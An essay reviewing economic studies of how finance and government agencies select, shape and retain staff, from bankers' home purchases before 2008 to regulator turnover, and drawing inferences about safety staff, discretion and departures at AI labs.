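Bankers leave more evidence of what they believe than AI researchers do. In the United States, public records show which houses bankers bought and when, and which financial advisers have a history of misconduct. Economists have used these records to study what people in finance expected before the 2008 crisis and how the industry sorts its staff.

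### Whether bankers foresaw the housing crash

Before the crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business known as securitization. Many people later assumed that the bankers had known the housing market would collapse. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the bankers' own homes. A banker who expected a crash might have kept selling mortgage securities for the bonus, but would have had little reason to buy a second house in 2005.

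Cheng and colleagues drew 400 middle managers from the list of people registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in January 2006, and took extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked at similar firms and their pay was also rising, but they had less reason to know about mortgages. A second comparison group of 400 lawyers represented wealthy people in general. These lawyers did not specialize in property and matched the managers in age and location.

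If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes early, or at least bought fewer than the analysts and lawyers did. They did neither:

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and moves to a costlier home in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
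| Return on homes and cash, 2000 to 2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The returns come from a simulation in which everyone pays for their homes in cash, so differences in borrowing do not affect them. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005. They made 3.7 more than the lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance.

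Bigger bonuses might explain the purchases. Among managers who bought homes, average income was 37% higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003, compared with 16% higher for analysts. But managers who knew that their bonuses depended on a bubble would have bought cheaper homes relative to their pay, and the average ratio of price to income instead rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. In 2007 and 2008, managers also had a high rate of selling the homes they had bought during the boom, especially if they had lost their jobs, which suggests that they had expected the boom to last.

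Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued the securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. Measured against keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, the issuers' managers did 6 percentage points worse in their home trading than the investors' managers. If they had been knowingly selling bad assets, they should have protected their own money better than the investors' managers did. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms that came through it best.

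These results suggest sincere optimism, but the evidence has gaps. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show. The managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Averages can also hide a minority who foresaw the crash. If 20 of the 400 had foreseen it and bought nothing, the group's rate of purchases would have dropped by about a twentieth, far too little to notice.

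### Whether the optimists were selected or made

Optimistic people may have chosen to work in securitization, or the work may have made them optimistic. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between the possible reasons the managers missed the bubble. They suspect that some workplaces foster groupthink and warn that changing how bankers are paid may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

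Departures could also have shaped the sample, because it includes only people who were still in the business in January 2006. Suppose 500 people worked in securitization in 2003 and 100 of them expected a crash. If 80 of those 100 had quit by the time of the conference, pessimists would make up about 5% of the remaining 420. A researcher who sampled the remaining group might blame the profession's culture for its optimism, even though 80 people who expected a crash had left.

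Cheng and colleagues followed the same people from 2000 to 2010, so arrivals and departures at their firms cannot explain changes in the group's behaviour. In 2000 and 2001 the managers bought homes at about the same adjusted rate as the analysts. In 2002 the managers' rate was higher by 6.5 purchases per 100 homeowners. If the managers had always been unusually keen on housing, the gap should have appeared from the start, so something about those years probably changed them. However, the yearly estimates are noisy, and someone who was always optimistic about housing may buy a second house only after a large bonus.

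Separating selection from experience properly requires measuring people before they enter the industry. Economists in Germany did this for trustworthiness, but nobody did it for beliefs about house prices.

### Who goes into finance

*Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) measured the trustworthiness of 265 business and economics students at Goethe University Frankfurt. In 2013, the students played a game for money. One player received 8 euros and could send any whole number of them to a second player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to give back. Every student stated what they would do in both roles, and the share they returned as the second player was the measure of trustworthiness. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they could imagine working in finance.

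More than six years later, the economists contacted the students again and found out what their first permanent jobs had been. They reached 86% of them, and 221 had finished studying and started work:

| | Students | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Low interest in finance (1 to 4) | 73 | 24.4% |
| Medium interest (5 or 6) | 93 | 21.5% |
| High interest (7) | 99 | 16.6% |
| First job outside finance | 146 | 22.7% |
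| First job in finance | 75 | 14.8% |
| High interest, first job outside finance | 37 | 20.8% |
| High interest, first job in finance | 46 | 11.7% |

The students who went into finance had returned about a third less than the others, years before they took the job. Internships might already have changed some of them by 2013, so Gill and colleagues repeated the analysis without anyone who had worked in finance by then. The gap grew from about 8 percentage points to 12. Gill, Heinz and Schumacher's earlier paper, *Trust, trustworthiness and selection into the financial industry*, also found no evidence that experience in the industry made students less trustworthy.

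Self-selection accounts for part of the pattern, since the students keenest on finance were already less trustworthy. The last two rows of the table suggest that further selection took place between wanting a finance job and getting one. Gill and colleagues conclude that the job market does not screen out less trustworthy people and may even favour them. Employers never saw the game's results, but they may have preferred a quality associated with returning less, such as competitiveness. The students may also have sorted themselves further. Those who ended up in finance had sent 54% of their job applications to financial firms, compared with 8% for the others, so some of the 37 who went elsewhere had probably lost interest.

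The difference is large on average but is a poor guide to any one person's behavior, since taking a job in finance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how much students returned. The economists found no such pattern for consulting or auditing, the next most common destinations. Students who went into finance and those who did not also trusted others with similar amounts of their own money. The published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2022), adds that students eager to work in finance were also less willing to cooperate.

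People who enter finance tend to stay. Within about three years of starting work, fewer than 4% of the Frankfurt graduates had moved into or out of the industry. Gill and colleagues cite another study, which found that 80% of people who began a career in finance were still there ten years later. The people hired in one decade therefore become senior managers in the next.

### What the workplace adds

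Finance could attract less trustworthy people and make its staff less honest. Comparing bankers with other professionals would mix the two effects. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) avoided this by comparing bankers with other bankers.

They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank, and the other answered questions about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and the bankers knew in advance which side would win. They would be paid only if they had won at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a particular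 banker had lied, but an honest group should report wins about half the time.

The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with chance. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of them cheated. Questions about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students.

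The bank had attracted and hired both groups in the same way, and people were assigned to them at random. The gap between the groups must therefore come from the questions or from chance, not from selection into banking. But selection could still determine how people respond to the questions. A bank might hire people who are honest at home but readily drop their scruples at work. The reminder would then make its staff cheat, while a randomly chosen person who joined the same bank might stay honest.

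The Frankfurt results need not conflict with the honesty of the bankers who answered everyday questions, because the two experiments measured different things. A student who keeps most of the money in the trust game breaks no rule and tells no lie, and may still report coin tosses truthfully.

Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the data could also mean that the bankers reminded of their profession behaved as it requires. The experiment leaves room for this reading because it paid only those who matched or beat a rival. In a summary of the study, the University of Zurich also cautioned that the experiment could not show that banking in general has a culture of dishonesty. The researchers had tested 80 people from other banks and found similar results, but they had no random sample of the industry.

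### A replication that most banks refused

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the coin-tossing task with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Thinking about work did not significantly increase the wins bankers reported in either sample. In the larger sample, bankers reminded of work reported about one percentage point more wins than those who were not, compared with a gap of 6.6 points in the original study. With that many people, chance would typically shift the gap by about 1.5 points, so an effect as large as the original should have been obvious.

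The Middle Eastern result is harder to interpret because the reminder may not have worked. As a check, both studies gave bankers word puzzles they could complete with either a banking term or an ordinary word. The reminded bankers in the Middle East chose no more banking terms than the others. However, many turned the letters meant to suggest "broker" into "cooker", a common local word for a stove, so the puzzles may have failed to detect the reminder's effect. The studies also differed in other ways, including a maximum prize of $140 instead of $200.

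Selection also affected the replication. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original study had attracted wide publicity, which gave banks that feared a bad result good reason to refuse. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that only banks with a sound culture accepted. Cohn and colleagues agreed that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to let their staff participate.

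This is nonresponse bias among employers instead of employees, and it could also affect a survey of AI labs. If only the labs that expected flattering results let researchers question their staff, the survey would give a misleading picture of the industry even if everyone at those labs responded.

The evidence for selection at entry is somewhat firmer than the evidence that the workplace corrupts people. The Frankfurt study measured people before they joined and followed most of them into work, though it covers only one university. The workplace effect appeared at one bank but not at two others, and it may well depend on the bank.

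Cohn and colleagues also ran an experiment on risk-taking, which is closer to the question about AI labs. They found that reminding bankers of their work made them take significantly less risk with real money. If banks taught their staff to be reckless, the reminder should have made them take more. The culture of the banks in the study, whatever its faults, does not seem to have encouraged risk-taking in general.

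### Where advisers go after misconduct

Selection continues after people enter an industry, because firms differ in whom they dismiss and whom they hire. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) traced this in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, using the public records of every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. The records list each adviser's employers, customer disputes, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations.

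About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so these public records were a useful warning to employers.

Many firms acted on misconduct. About 48% of advisers left their firm within a year of committing it, compared with 19% of other advisers in a typical year. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. As a result, about 73% of advisers who committed misconduct were still in the industry a year later, 52% at the same firm and 21% at a new one.

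The firms that hired these advisers tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff. They also paid less, so the advisers lost some income. Strict firms thus supplied staff to more tolerant ones, and the gap between them widened without any adviser becoming more or less honest. A regulator who looked only at the strict firms would have seen standards improve, even though most of the offenders were still handling clients' savings.

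Tolerant firms may also have encouraged misconduct among people who arrived with clean records. The rehiring figures show that sorting took place, but not how much of the difference between firms it explains.

### The standing of risk managers

Banks employ risk managers to estimate how much the bank could lose and to object to loans or trades that seem too dangerous. This makes the role the closest equivalent in finance to safety work at an AI lab. As with safety staff, a bank can have many risk managers and still give them little influence.

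Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured that influence at large American bank holding companies. Their index used public disclosures, such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had banking experience.

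Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk (the danger of rare but very large losses) during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The timing makes it unlikely that losses alone prompted banks to strengthen or weaken their risk managers, but it does not prove that the risk managers prevented losses. Cautious chief executives may both pay their risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's standing would be more a sign of the bank's caution than a cause of it. Either way, the index was a warning that investors could have found in company filings, without asking anyone what they believed.

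Paul Moore's case shows how hard it can be to interpret a single departure. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, removed him in 2004. The bank nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a rescue. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, Moore said he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its drive for sales had outrun its controls. He also said that his replacement came from a sales role and had never worked as a risk manager.

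HBOS rejected this account. It had treated Moore's departure as part of a reorganization. It said the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his allegations in 2005 and found that the evidence did not support them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Crosby, who had become deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, said the allegations had no merit but resigned from that post soon after they became public.

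The bank's failure does not settle the dispute. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the collapse in 2013, harshly criticised risk control at HBOS, which fits Moore's general complaint. But the largest losses came from lending to companies, while much of Moore's work had concerned selling products to ordinary customers, so HBOS might have failed even if he had stayed and won every argument about sales.

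Moore had also settled an unfair dismissal claim on terms that restricted what he could say, much as OpenAI's exit agreements later restricted departing employees. For more than four years, outsiders could see that a risk manager had left, but not why.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

The mortgage managers are the best reason to think that optimism at AI labs may be sincere. They had excellent access to information and a strong financial interest in being right about their own homes, yet they bought more eagerly than stock analysts did. An AI researcher who holds valuable shares and plans for a long retirement may likewise sincerely believe that the work is safe enough, but that sincerity is weak evidence that the researcher is correct.

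Rehiring plausibly has a counterpart at AI labs too. Staff move freely between frontier labs, and a researcher whom one lab considers careless could find work at a lab with looser standards. A lab that takes warnings seriously could likewise hire people whose last employer found them tiresome. In both cases, labs would differ more in their attitudes to risk while the overall mix in the industry stayed the same. However, AI researchers have no public disciplinary records like those of financial advisers, so nobody can measure this as Egan, Matvos and Seru did.

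The comparison is weaker where the studies measure honesty or conduct, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can be equally honest. The Frankfurt study therefore gives no reason to think that AI labs attract untrustworthy people, or that trustworthy people would worry more about AI. It is mainly useful here for its method. A researcher could ask machine learning students about their risk beliefs now and check in six years which of them had joined frontier labs. The Frankfurt study paid its participants only about 16,000 euros in total, but a third of them went into finance because Frankfurt is a financial centre. Frontier labs take a much smaller share of graduates, so a similar study would need thousands of students, or a sample from the few courses where the labs recruit most heavily.

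The housing test would be harder to apply to AI labs. A banker who expected a crash could avoid losses by selling a house, so keeping it was evidence that the banker didn't expect one. Lab staff can't reduce their exposure to human extinction by selling anything, so a researcher who puts that risk at 30% may still buy a home and save for retirement, since those plans make sense in the 70% of cases where it doesn't happen. Personal finances could reveal whether lab staff expect their employer to prosper, but would be weak evidence of whether they expect a catastrophe.

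Finance also has many past losses to learn from. Some borrowers default every year, so a bank can compare its forecasts with the results and see which managers are too optimistic. After a crisis, researchers can rank banks by how much they lost, as Ellul and Yerramilli did. AI labs can learn from past security breaches and misbehaving models, but they have had no catastrophe to check anyone's estimate against.

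Still, mortgage bankers' experience of ordinary losses did not prepare them for an exceptional one. Cheng and colleagues quote a transcript from August 2007, when house prices were already falling, in which an executive at the insurer AIG told investors it was hard even to imagine losing a dollar on the mortgage securities the company had insured. A year later, the contracts insuring those securities had brought AIG close to bankruptcy.

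## Selection among the staff of regulatory agencies

Government regulators are partly responsible for noticing risks like AIG's, and their agencies select staff too, though less through pay than banks do. People who care about an agency's mission will often work there for less than they could earn elsewhere. For example, environmentalists are more likely to apply to the Environmental Protection Agency than to the Office of Surface Mining, as Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) point out in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*. The same people may leave if a new president reverses the mission, so an agency's outlook can change even if nobody there changes their mind. Unlike the labs, the US government keeps detailed career records that researchers can use to measure this.

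### Why an agency might want biased staff

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, modelled an official who decides whether to give a client something, such as an operation, a visa or freedom from a tax audit. Getting the decision right takes effort that the employer cannot observe, and officials differ in how much they care about their clients. Prendergast concluded that the employer should hire the person with the strongest personal reason to work hard, who is usually biased for or against the client, rather than someone who shares its own priorities.

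Whether staff should be biased for or against an agency's clients depends on whether the clients gain from accurate decisions. A patient wants heart surgery only if it is needed, so a doctor who cares about patients will diagnose carefully. But people who have cheated on their taxes gain more from escaping an audit than honest taxpayers do, so taxpayers as a group benefit when inspectors are careless. An inspector who sympathized with taxpayers would have little reason to investigate thoroughly, and a suspicious one would work harder.

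The 2004 draft of Prendergast's paper adds that clients complain about mistakes that hurt them but not about those in their favour, as shoppers may when a cashier gives the wrong change. Complaints correct some of the harmful errors, so clients lose less from careless officials than one would expect. This strengthens the case for hiring officials who are hostile to clients.

Prendergast cites a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients important, while only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or helping the general public. Studies of police officers describe them as unusually suspicious. Prendergast acknowledges that people may have brought these attitudes to the job or acquired them there. Other research found that social workers who felt less committed to their clients were more likely to quit, so departures probably explain some of social workers'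 emphasis on clients.

### Why a job can attract opposite extremes

Employers often cannot tell what applicants care about. In Prendergast's model, the employer then has to choose at random among the applicants, who may come from both ends of the range of preferences.

A job in which clients benefit from accurate decisions attracts people who care a great deal about clients and people who care little. Those who care a great deal apply because they expect to do better than whoever would otherwise get the post. Those who care little apply because they can collect the salary without much effort and the harm to clients doesn't trouble them. People in between stay away because they don't care enough to work hard but would regret taking the place of someone who would have.

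An average can hide this pattern. If half of a lab's safety team puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other half puts it at 40%, the team's average is 21%, which is 19 points away from every member's estimate.

The split appears only if people's preferences differ widely, the job leaves room for judgment and the pay is fairly low. If the pay is high enough, everyone applies and the employer gets a cross-section. A raise can reduce the staff's average effort because it attracts people interested only in the money.

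The model also assumes that people care about what happens to clients whether or not they take the job. Prendergast admits this has the odd implication that pacifists should want to join the army, because they would shoot fewer people than whoever would otherwise serve. In practice, many pacifists refuse because they don't want to take part at all. People who worry about AI are similarly divided over whether to work at labs.

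### Why committed staff need discretion

An agency that attracts committed people also has to keep them. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models how a legislature could do this when other employers pay more. Officials in the model are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who care only about material rewards. In their first period in the job, officials can put effort into becoming experts. They then decide whether to stay for a second period or leave for better pay. The legislature decides how much discretion to give officials, meaning how far they may depart from the policy it would choose itself.

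The figures in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. The agency pays 100 and an outside employer pays 140. To a zealot, policy is worth 10 if an uninformed newcomer makes it, 30 if an expert newcomer with little discretion makes it, and 80 if the zealot makes it with wide discretion. One newcomer in four is a zealot who will become an expert. If the current zealot leaves, policy is therefore worth 15 to them on average, and leaving is worth 155 in total, including the outside salary.

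| | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slacker | 100 | 140 | Leaves |
| Zealot with wide discretion | 180 | 155 | Stays |
| Zealot with a newcomer's discretion | 130 | 155 | Leaves |

Gailmard and Patty call discretion "a substitute for money, but only for zealots". The legislature can keep the zealot by granting discretion instead of matching the outside salary.

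Job security matters because much of what an official learns is useful only inside the agency. Suppose a zealot will make the effort to become an expert only if it improves policy by more than 25 units in total. With a newcomer's discretion, expertise improves policy by 20 units in the first period, so a zealot who expected to lose the job after that period would not make the effort. The prospect of a second period with wide discretion makes it worthwhile.

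Only a quarter of recruits are zealots, but everyone who stays for the second period is one. Senior staff are therefore more committed than junior staff, although nobody persuaded them to be. If the legislature withdraws the extra discretion, the zealots leave along with the slackers, and the share of zealots in the agency returns to a quarter.

Zealots may also leave because they trust others to do the work. If three newcomers in four were zealots, policy would be worth 25 after a departure instead of 15. The current zealot would then accept an unexpected outside offer of 160, since leaving would be worth 185. With fewer zealots among the newcomers, leaving would be worth only 175, and the zealot would refuse the same offer. Committed people therefore have more reason to stay when their likely replacements are less committed, as long as those who stay keep their discretion. This works against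 evaporative cooling.

When the legislature gives agency staff discretion, zealots use it to pursue their own aims. If the legislature decides that expertise isn't worth this, it allows no discretion, so nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after the first period. Gailmard and Patty call this outcome clerkship and the alternative politicized competence. The legislature would prefer experts with no agenda, but it cannot get them in this model because slackers never find it worthwhile to learn the job.

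### Who leaves when the president changes

Elections are a useful test of the model because a new president can suddenly take influence away from senior officials. Bolton and colleagues examined the records of about 3.5 million civilian federal employees from 1988 to 2011, leaving out political appointees and the Defense Department. They published the final version in 2021, but the figures below come from the 2019 revision of their working paper.

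A new administration had its clearest effect on departures in the career Senior Executive Service, about 7,000 top managers who often work directly with the president's appointees. In most years 7.7% of them left, but in the first year of a new administration 9.3% did, or about 110 extra departures. At lower grades the effect was tiny or reversed. Staff in the grades just below the senior executives were slightly less likely to leave in that first year, perhaps because the vacancies above them had improved their chances of promotion. How a resignation affects an agency's outlook therefore depends partly on who fills the vacant post.

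Bolton and colleagues also used expert ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. Senior executives were more likely to leave liberal agencies under Republican presidents and conservative agencies under Democratic ones. The difference was largest in the third year of an administration, at 1.7 percentage points, and disappeared after that. Over the first three years, these are the estimated departures from an agency that is high on the president's agenda, and what political conditions add to them:

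| | Senior career executives who leave within three years |
|---|---|
| No transition and no political mismatch | 19.75% |
| Added by a change of president | +1.41 points |
| Added by a mismatch with the president's politics | +2.82 points |
| Added by being low on the president's agenda | +1.87 points |
| Total | 25.85% |

Even in the worst case, about three-quarters of the executives stay. The mismatch adds about three departures for every hundred executives. If those three held views 30 points from their colleagues' on a 100-point scale, their leaving would shift the average view among senior executives by less than one point.

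The ratings describe agencies, not individuals, so the additional employees who left may not have been those who disagreed most with the president. Some may have wanted to leave, while others may have left because the new appointees sidelined them. During the first Trump administration, for example, the interior secretary, who complained that 30% of the department's staff were disloyal, reassigned scores of its most experienced executives, and some civil servants quit.

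### Appointees and career staff

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, measured individuals' politics more directly. They searched voter registration data for 2.9 million federal employees who served between 1997 and 2019, and found a party affiliation for about two-thirds of them. For voters in 15 states that do not record party, the data supplier estimated their affiliation.

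| | Political appointees | Career civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of federal positions | 0.24% | 99.76% |
| Change in Democrats' share under a Democratic president | +49.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Change in Republicans' share under a Republican president | +45.8 points | 0.0 points |

The composition effect is therefore very large among appointees and close to zero among career staff. Self-selection explains little of the change among appointees, because each new administration makes nearly all of them leave and chooses their successors.

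Appointees hold 0.24% of positions, so a swing of about 49 points in their Democratic share changes the share of the whole workforce by about 0.12 points. But the appointees include cabinet secretaries and agency heads, so an average weighted by influence would change much more.

Each employee has a single party label for the entire period, so the method can detect changes in who works for the government but not when an employee switches parties. The party records date from 2014 to 2020, so someone who switched in 2005 would have the later label for the 1990s as well. This is probably a small problem, since only 6% of the employees changed party across the four sets of voter records.

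Spenkuch and colleagues also looked for less obvious kinds of selection. Career staff who shared the president's party did not advance noticeably faster, and other career staff were no more likely to be transferred out of Washington. Departures did not rise meaningfully around transitions, except among senior career executives at the end of the Obama administration. New recruits to the senior career executive ranks were 5.7% more likely than usual to be Democrats under a Democratic president, and 10.1% more likely to be Republicans under a Republican one. These are relative increases, so if 40% were normally Democrats, the share would rise to about 42% under a Democratic president.

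Many civil servants may stay because a long government career is worth more to them than avoiding a few years under a president they dislike. Others stay because they hope to influence policy from inside. One senior diplomat resigned over the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement but encouraged colleagues to remain.

### Staff who disagree and stay

Staying also has drawbacks. Spenkuch and colleagues studied 15,187 procurement officers, who buy services and construction work for the government, and about 1.1 million of their contracts from 2004 to 2019. They compared each officer's results under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party, so differences between people who support each party cannot explain the findings.

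On average, contracts cost 18.6% more than their initial value. The overrun was about one percentage point larger when the officer and the president belonged to different parties, a relative increase of about 6%. The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. It appeared after both the 2008 and the 2016 elections. Officers from a different party than the president did not receive harder contracts or a heavier workload.

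Low morale is a plausible cause. In 5.6 million responses to a government staff survey, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger belief in their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. The survey had no question about party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's sex, minority status and department.

A low departure rate doesn't show that staff agree with their leaders. A lab could keep all its worried employees and still lose some of the benefit of having them if they come to think their work is pointless.

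### The revolving door between regulators and banks

Banking regulators can leave for better-paid jobs in the industry. Critics of this "revolving door" fear capture, in which regulators go easy on banks that might later hire them. Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the 2008 crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Others think the revolving door helps agencies attract skilled people, as Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) explains.

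*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 career histories of current and former staff of American banking regulators, collected from a professional networking site. More staff left for the private sector during booms, when banks may be taking on the risks that cause the next crisis. Better-educated staff left sooner.

About 88% of those who started in 1988 spent at least three years in regulation, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. These figures imply that about 4% and 14% left each year. The later rate is between the 11% and 18% implied by SignalFire's retention figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, though moving from one regulatory agency to another does not count as leaving. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because someone who spent a few months at an agency in 1988 may have left it off an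 online CV decades later.

Lucca and colleagues then compared these moves with the toughest enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices. Under what they call the "quid pro quo" view, banks reward leniency, so fewer regulators should move to banks when enforcement is strict. Under their alternative, the "regulatory schooling" view, regulators profit from complicated rules because banks will pay for people who understand them. When enforcement is intense, more people should then join the agencies to learn the rules, and more should leave to sell that knowledge.

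Workers moved between regulators and banks more often, in both directions, when enforcement was intense, which fits regulatory schooling better than quid pro quo. It also fits a simpler explanation, that banks under pressure need people who know what regulators want. Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat naive and say it cannot rule out favours in individual cases. A few regulators could go easy on a future employer without changing the overall pattern.

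None of this evidence measures what regulators believe, so the agencies may be losing skill without any change in their average view of banks. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moves between regulators and banks could make it even harder for regulators to attract and keep talented people. A ban on moves from government AI institutes to AI labs would probably carry the same risk.

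### What discretion might do at an AI lab

None of these studies covers an AI lab, so their lessons for labs are inferences. The main lesson is that safety staff who worry about catastrophe should be more likely to stay if they have real discretion, such as the power to delay a release or control over their own computing resources. Discretion should matter less to colleagues who see safety work as an ordinary job. If a lab takes it away, the worried staff should leave first, even if their pay stays the same. OpenAI's closure of its safety teams and the departures around it fit this prediction, but some of those who left had other reasons.

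Gailmard and Patty assume that officials could earn more elsewhere, but a lab employee with valuable unvested shares may lose money by leaving. Zealots and slackers would then both stay, and how long someone had stayed would be weak evidence of what they believe. Discretion should have more effect on who stays once employees own their shares outright and can sell them.

Rival labs also make it harder to keep people. In the model, an official who leaves loses all influence over policy, but a safety researcher who changes labs may gain influence over the new employer's decisions. If a rival offered the zealot in the earlier example influence worth another 30, leaving would be worth 185, more than the 180 from staying with wide discretion. To keep the zealot, the old lab would have to offer more discretion, more money or both.

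Labs also find it harder than agencies do to make believable promises. Civil servants have strong protection against dismissal, while a lab can dissolve a safety team within a year of creating it. Civil servants who dislike a president can wait for the next one while their agency's legal duties remain in force. A lab's chief executive has no fixed term and can change the company's priorities without a legislature's approval.

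For these reasons, departures at labs probably depend more on belief than they do in the civil service. About 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff left within eight months, while about a quarter of senior federal executives leave over three years under the worst political conditions. However, the OpenAI group was tiny. Hiring also matters more at labs, because only about 6% of federal employees leave in a typical year, so a stable agency needs few recruits.

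Prendergast's model suggests that a lab wanting accurate reviews of its releases might do best with reviewers who are more suspicious than its leaders. A product team wants approval whether or not its model is safe, much as taxpayers want to avoid an audit whether or not they are honest. The team will therefore appeal a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval. High pay would make suspicious reviewers harder to find, because it also attracts applicants with no particular interest in safety.

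Leaders may still refuse to give reviewers much discretion, because the company could lose its lead if reviewers delay a release. Safety staff would then work much like clerks, completing the required checks but having little say over what happens next. A lab could test whether discretion makes staff more likely to stay by giving some safety teams more authority than others at the same pay, then comparing how many people leave each team over the next two years.
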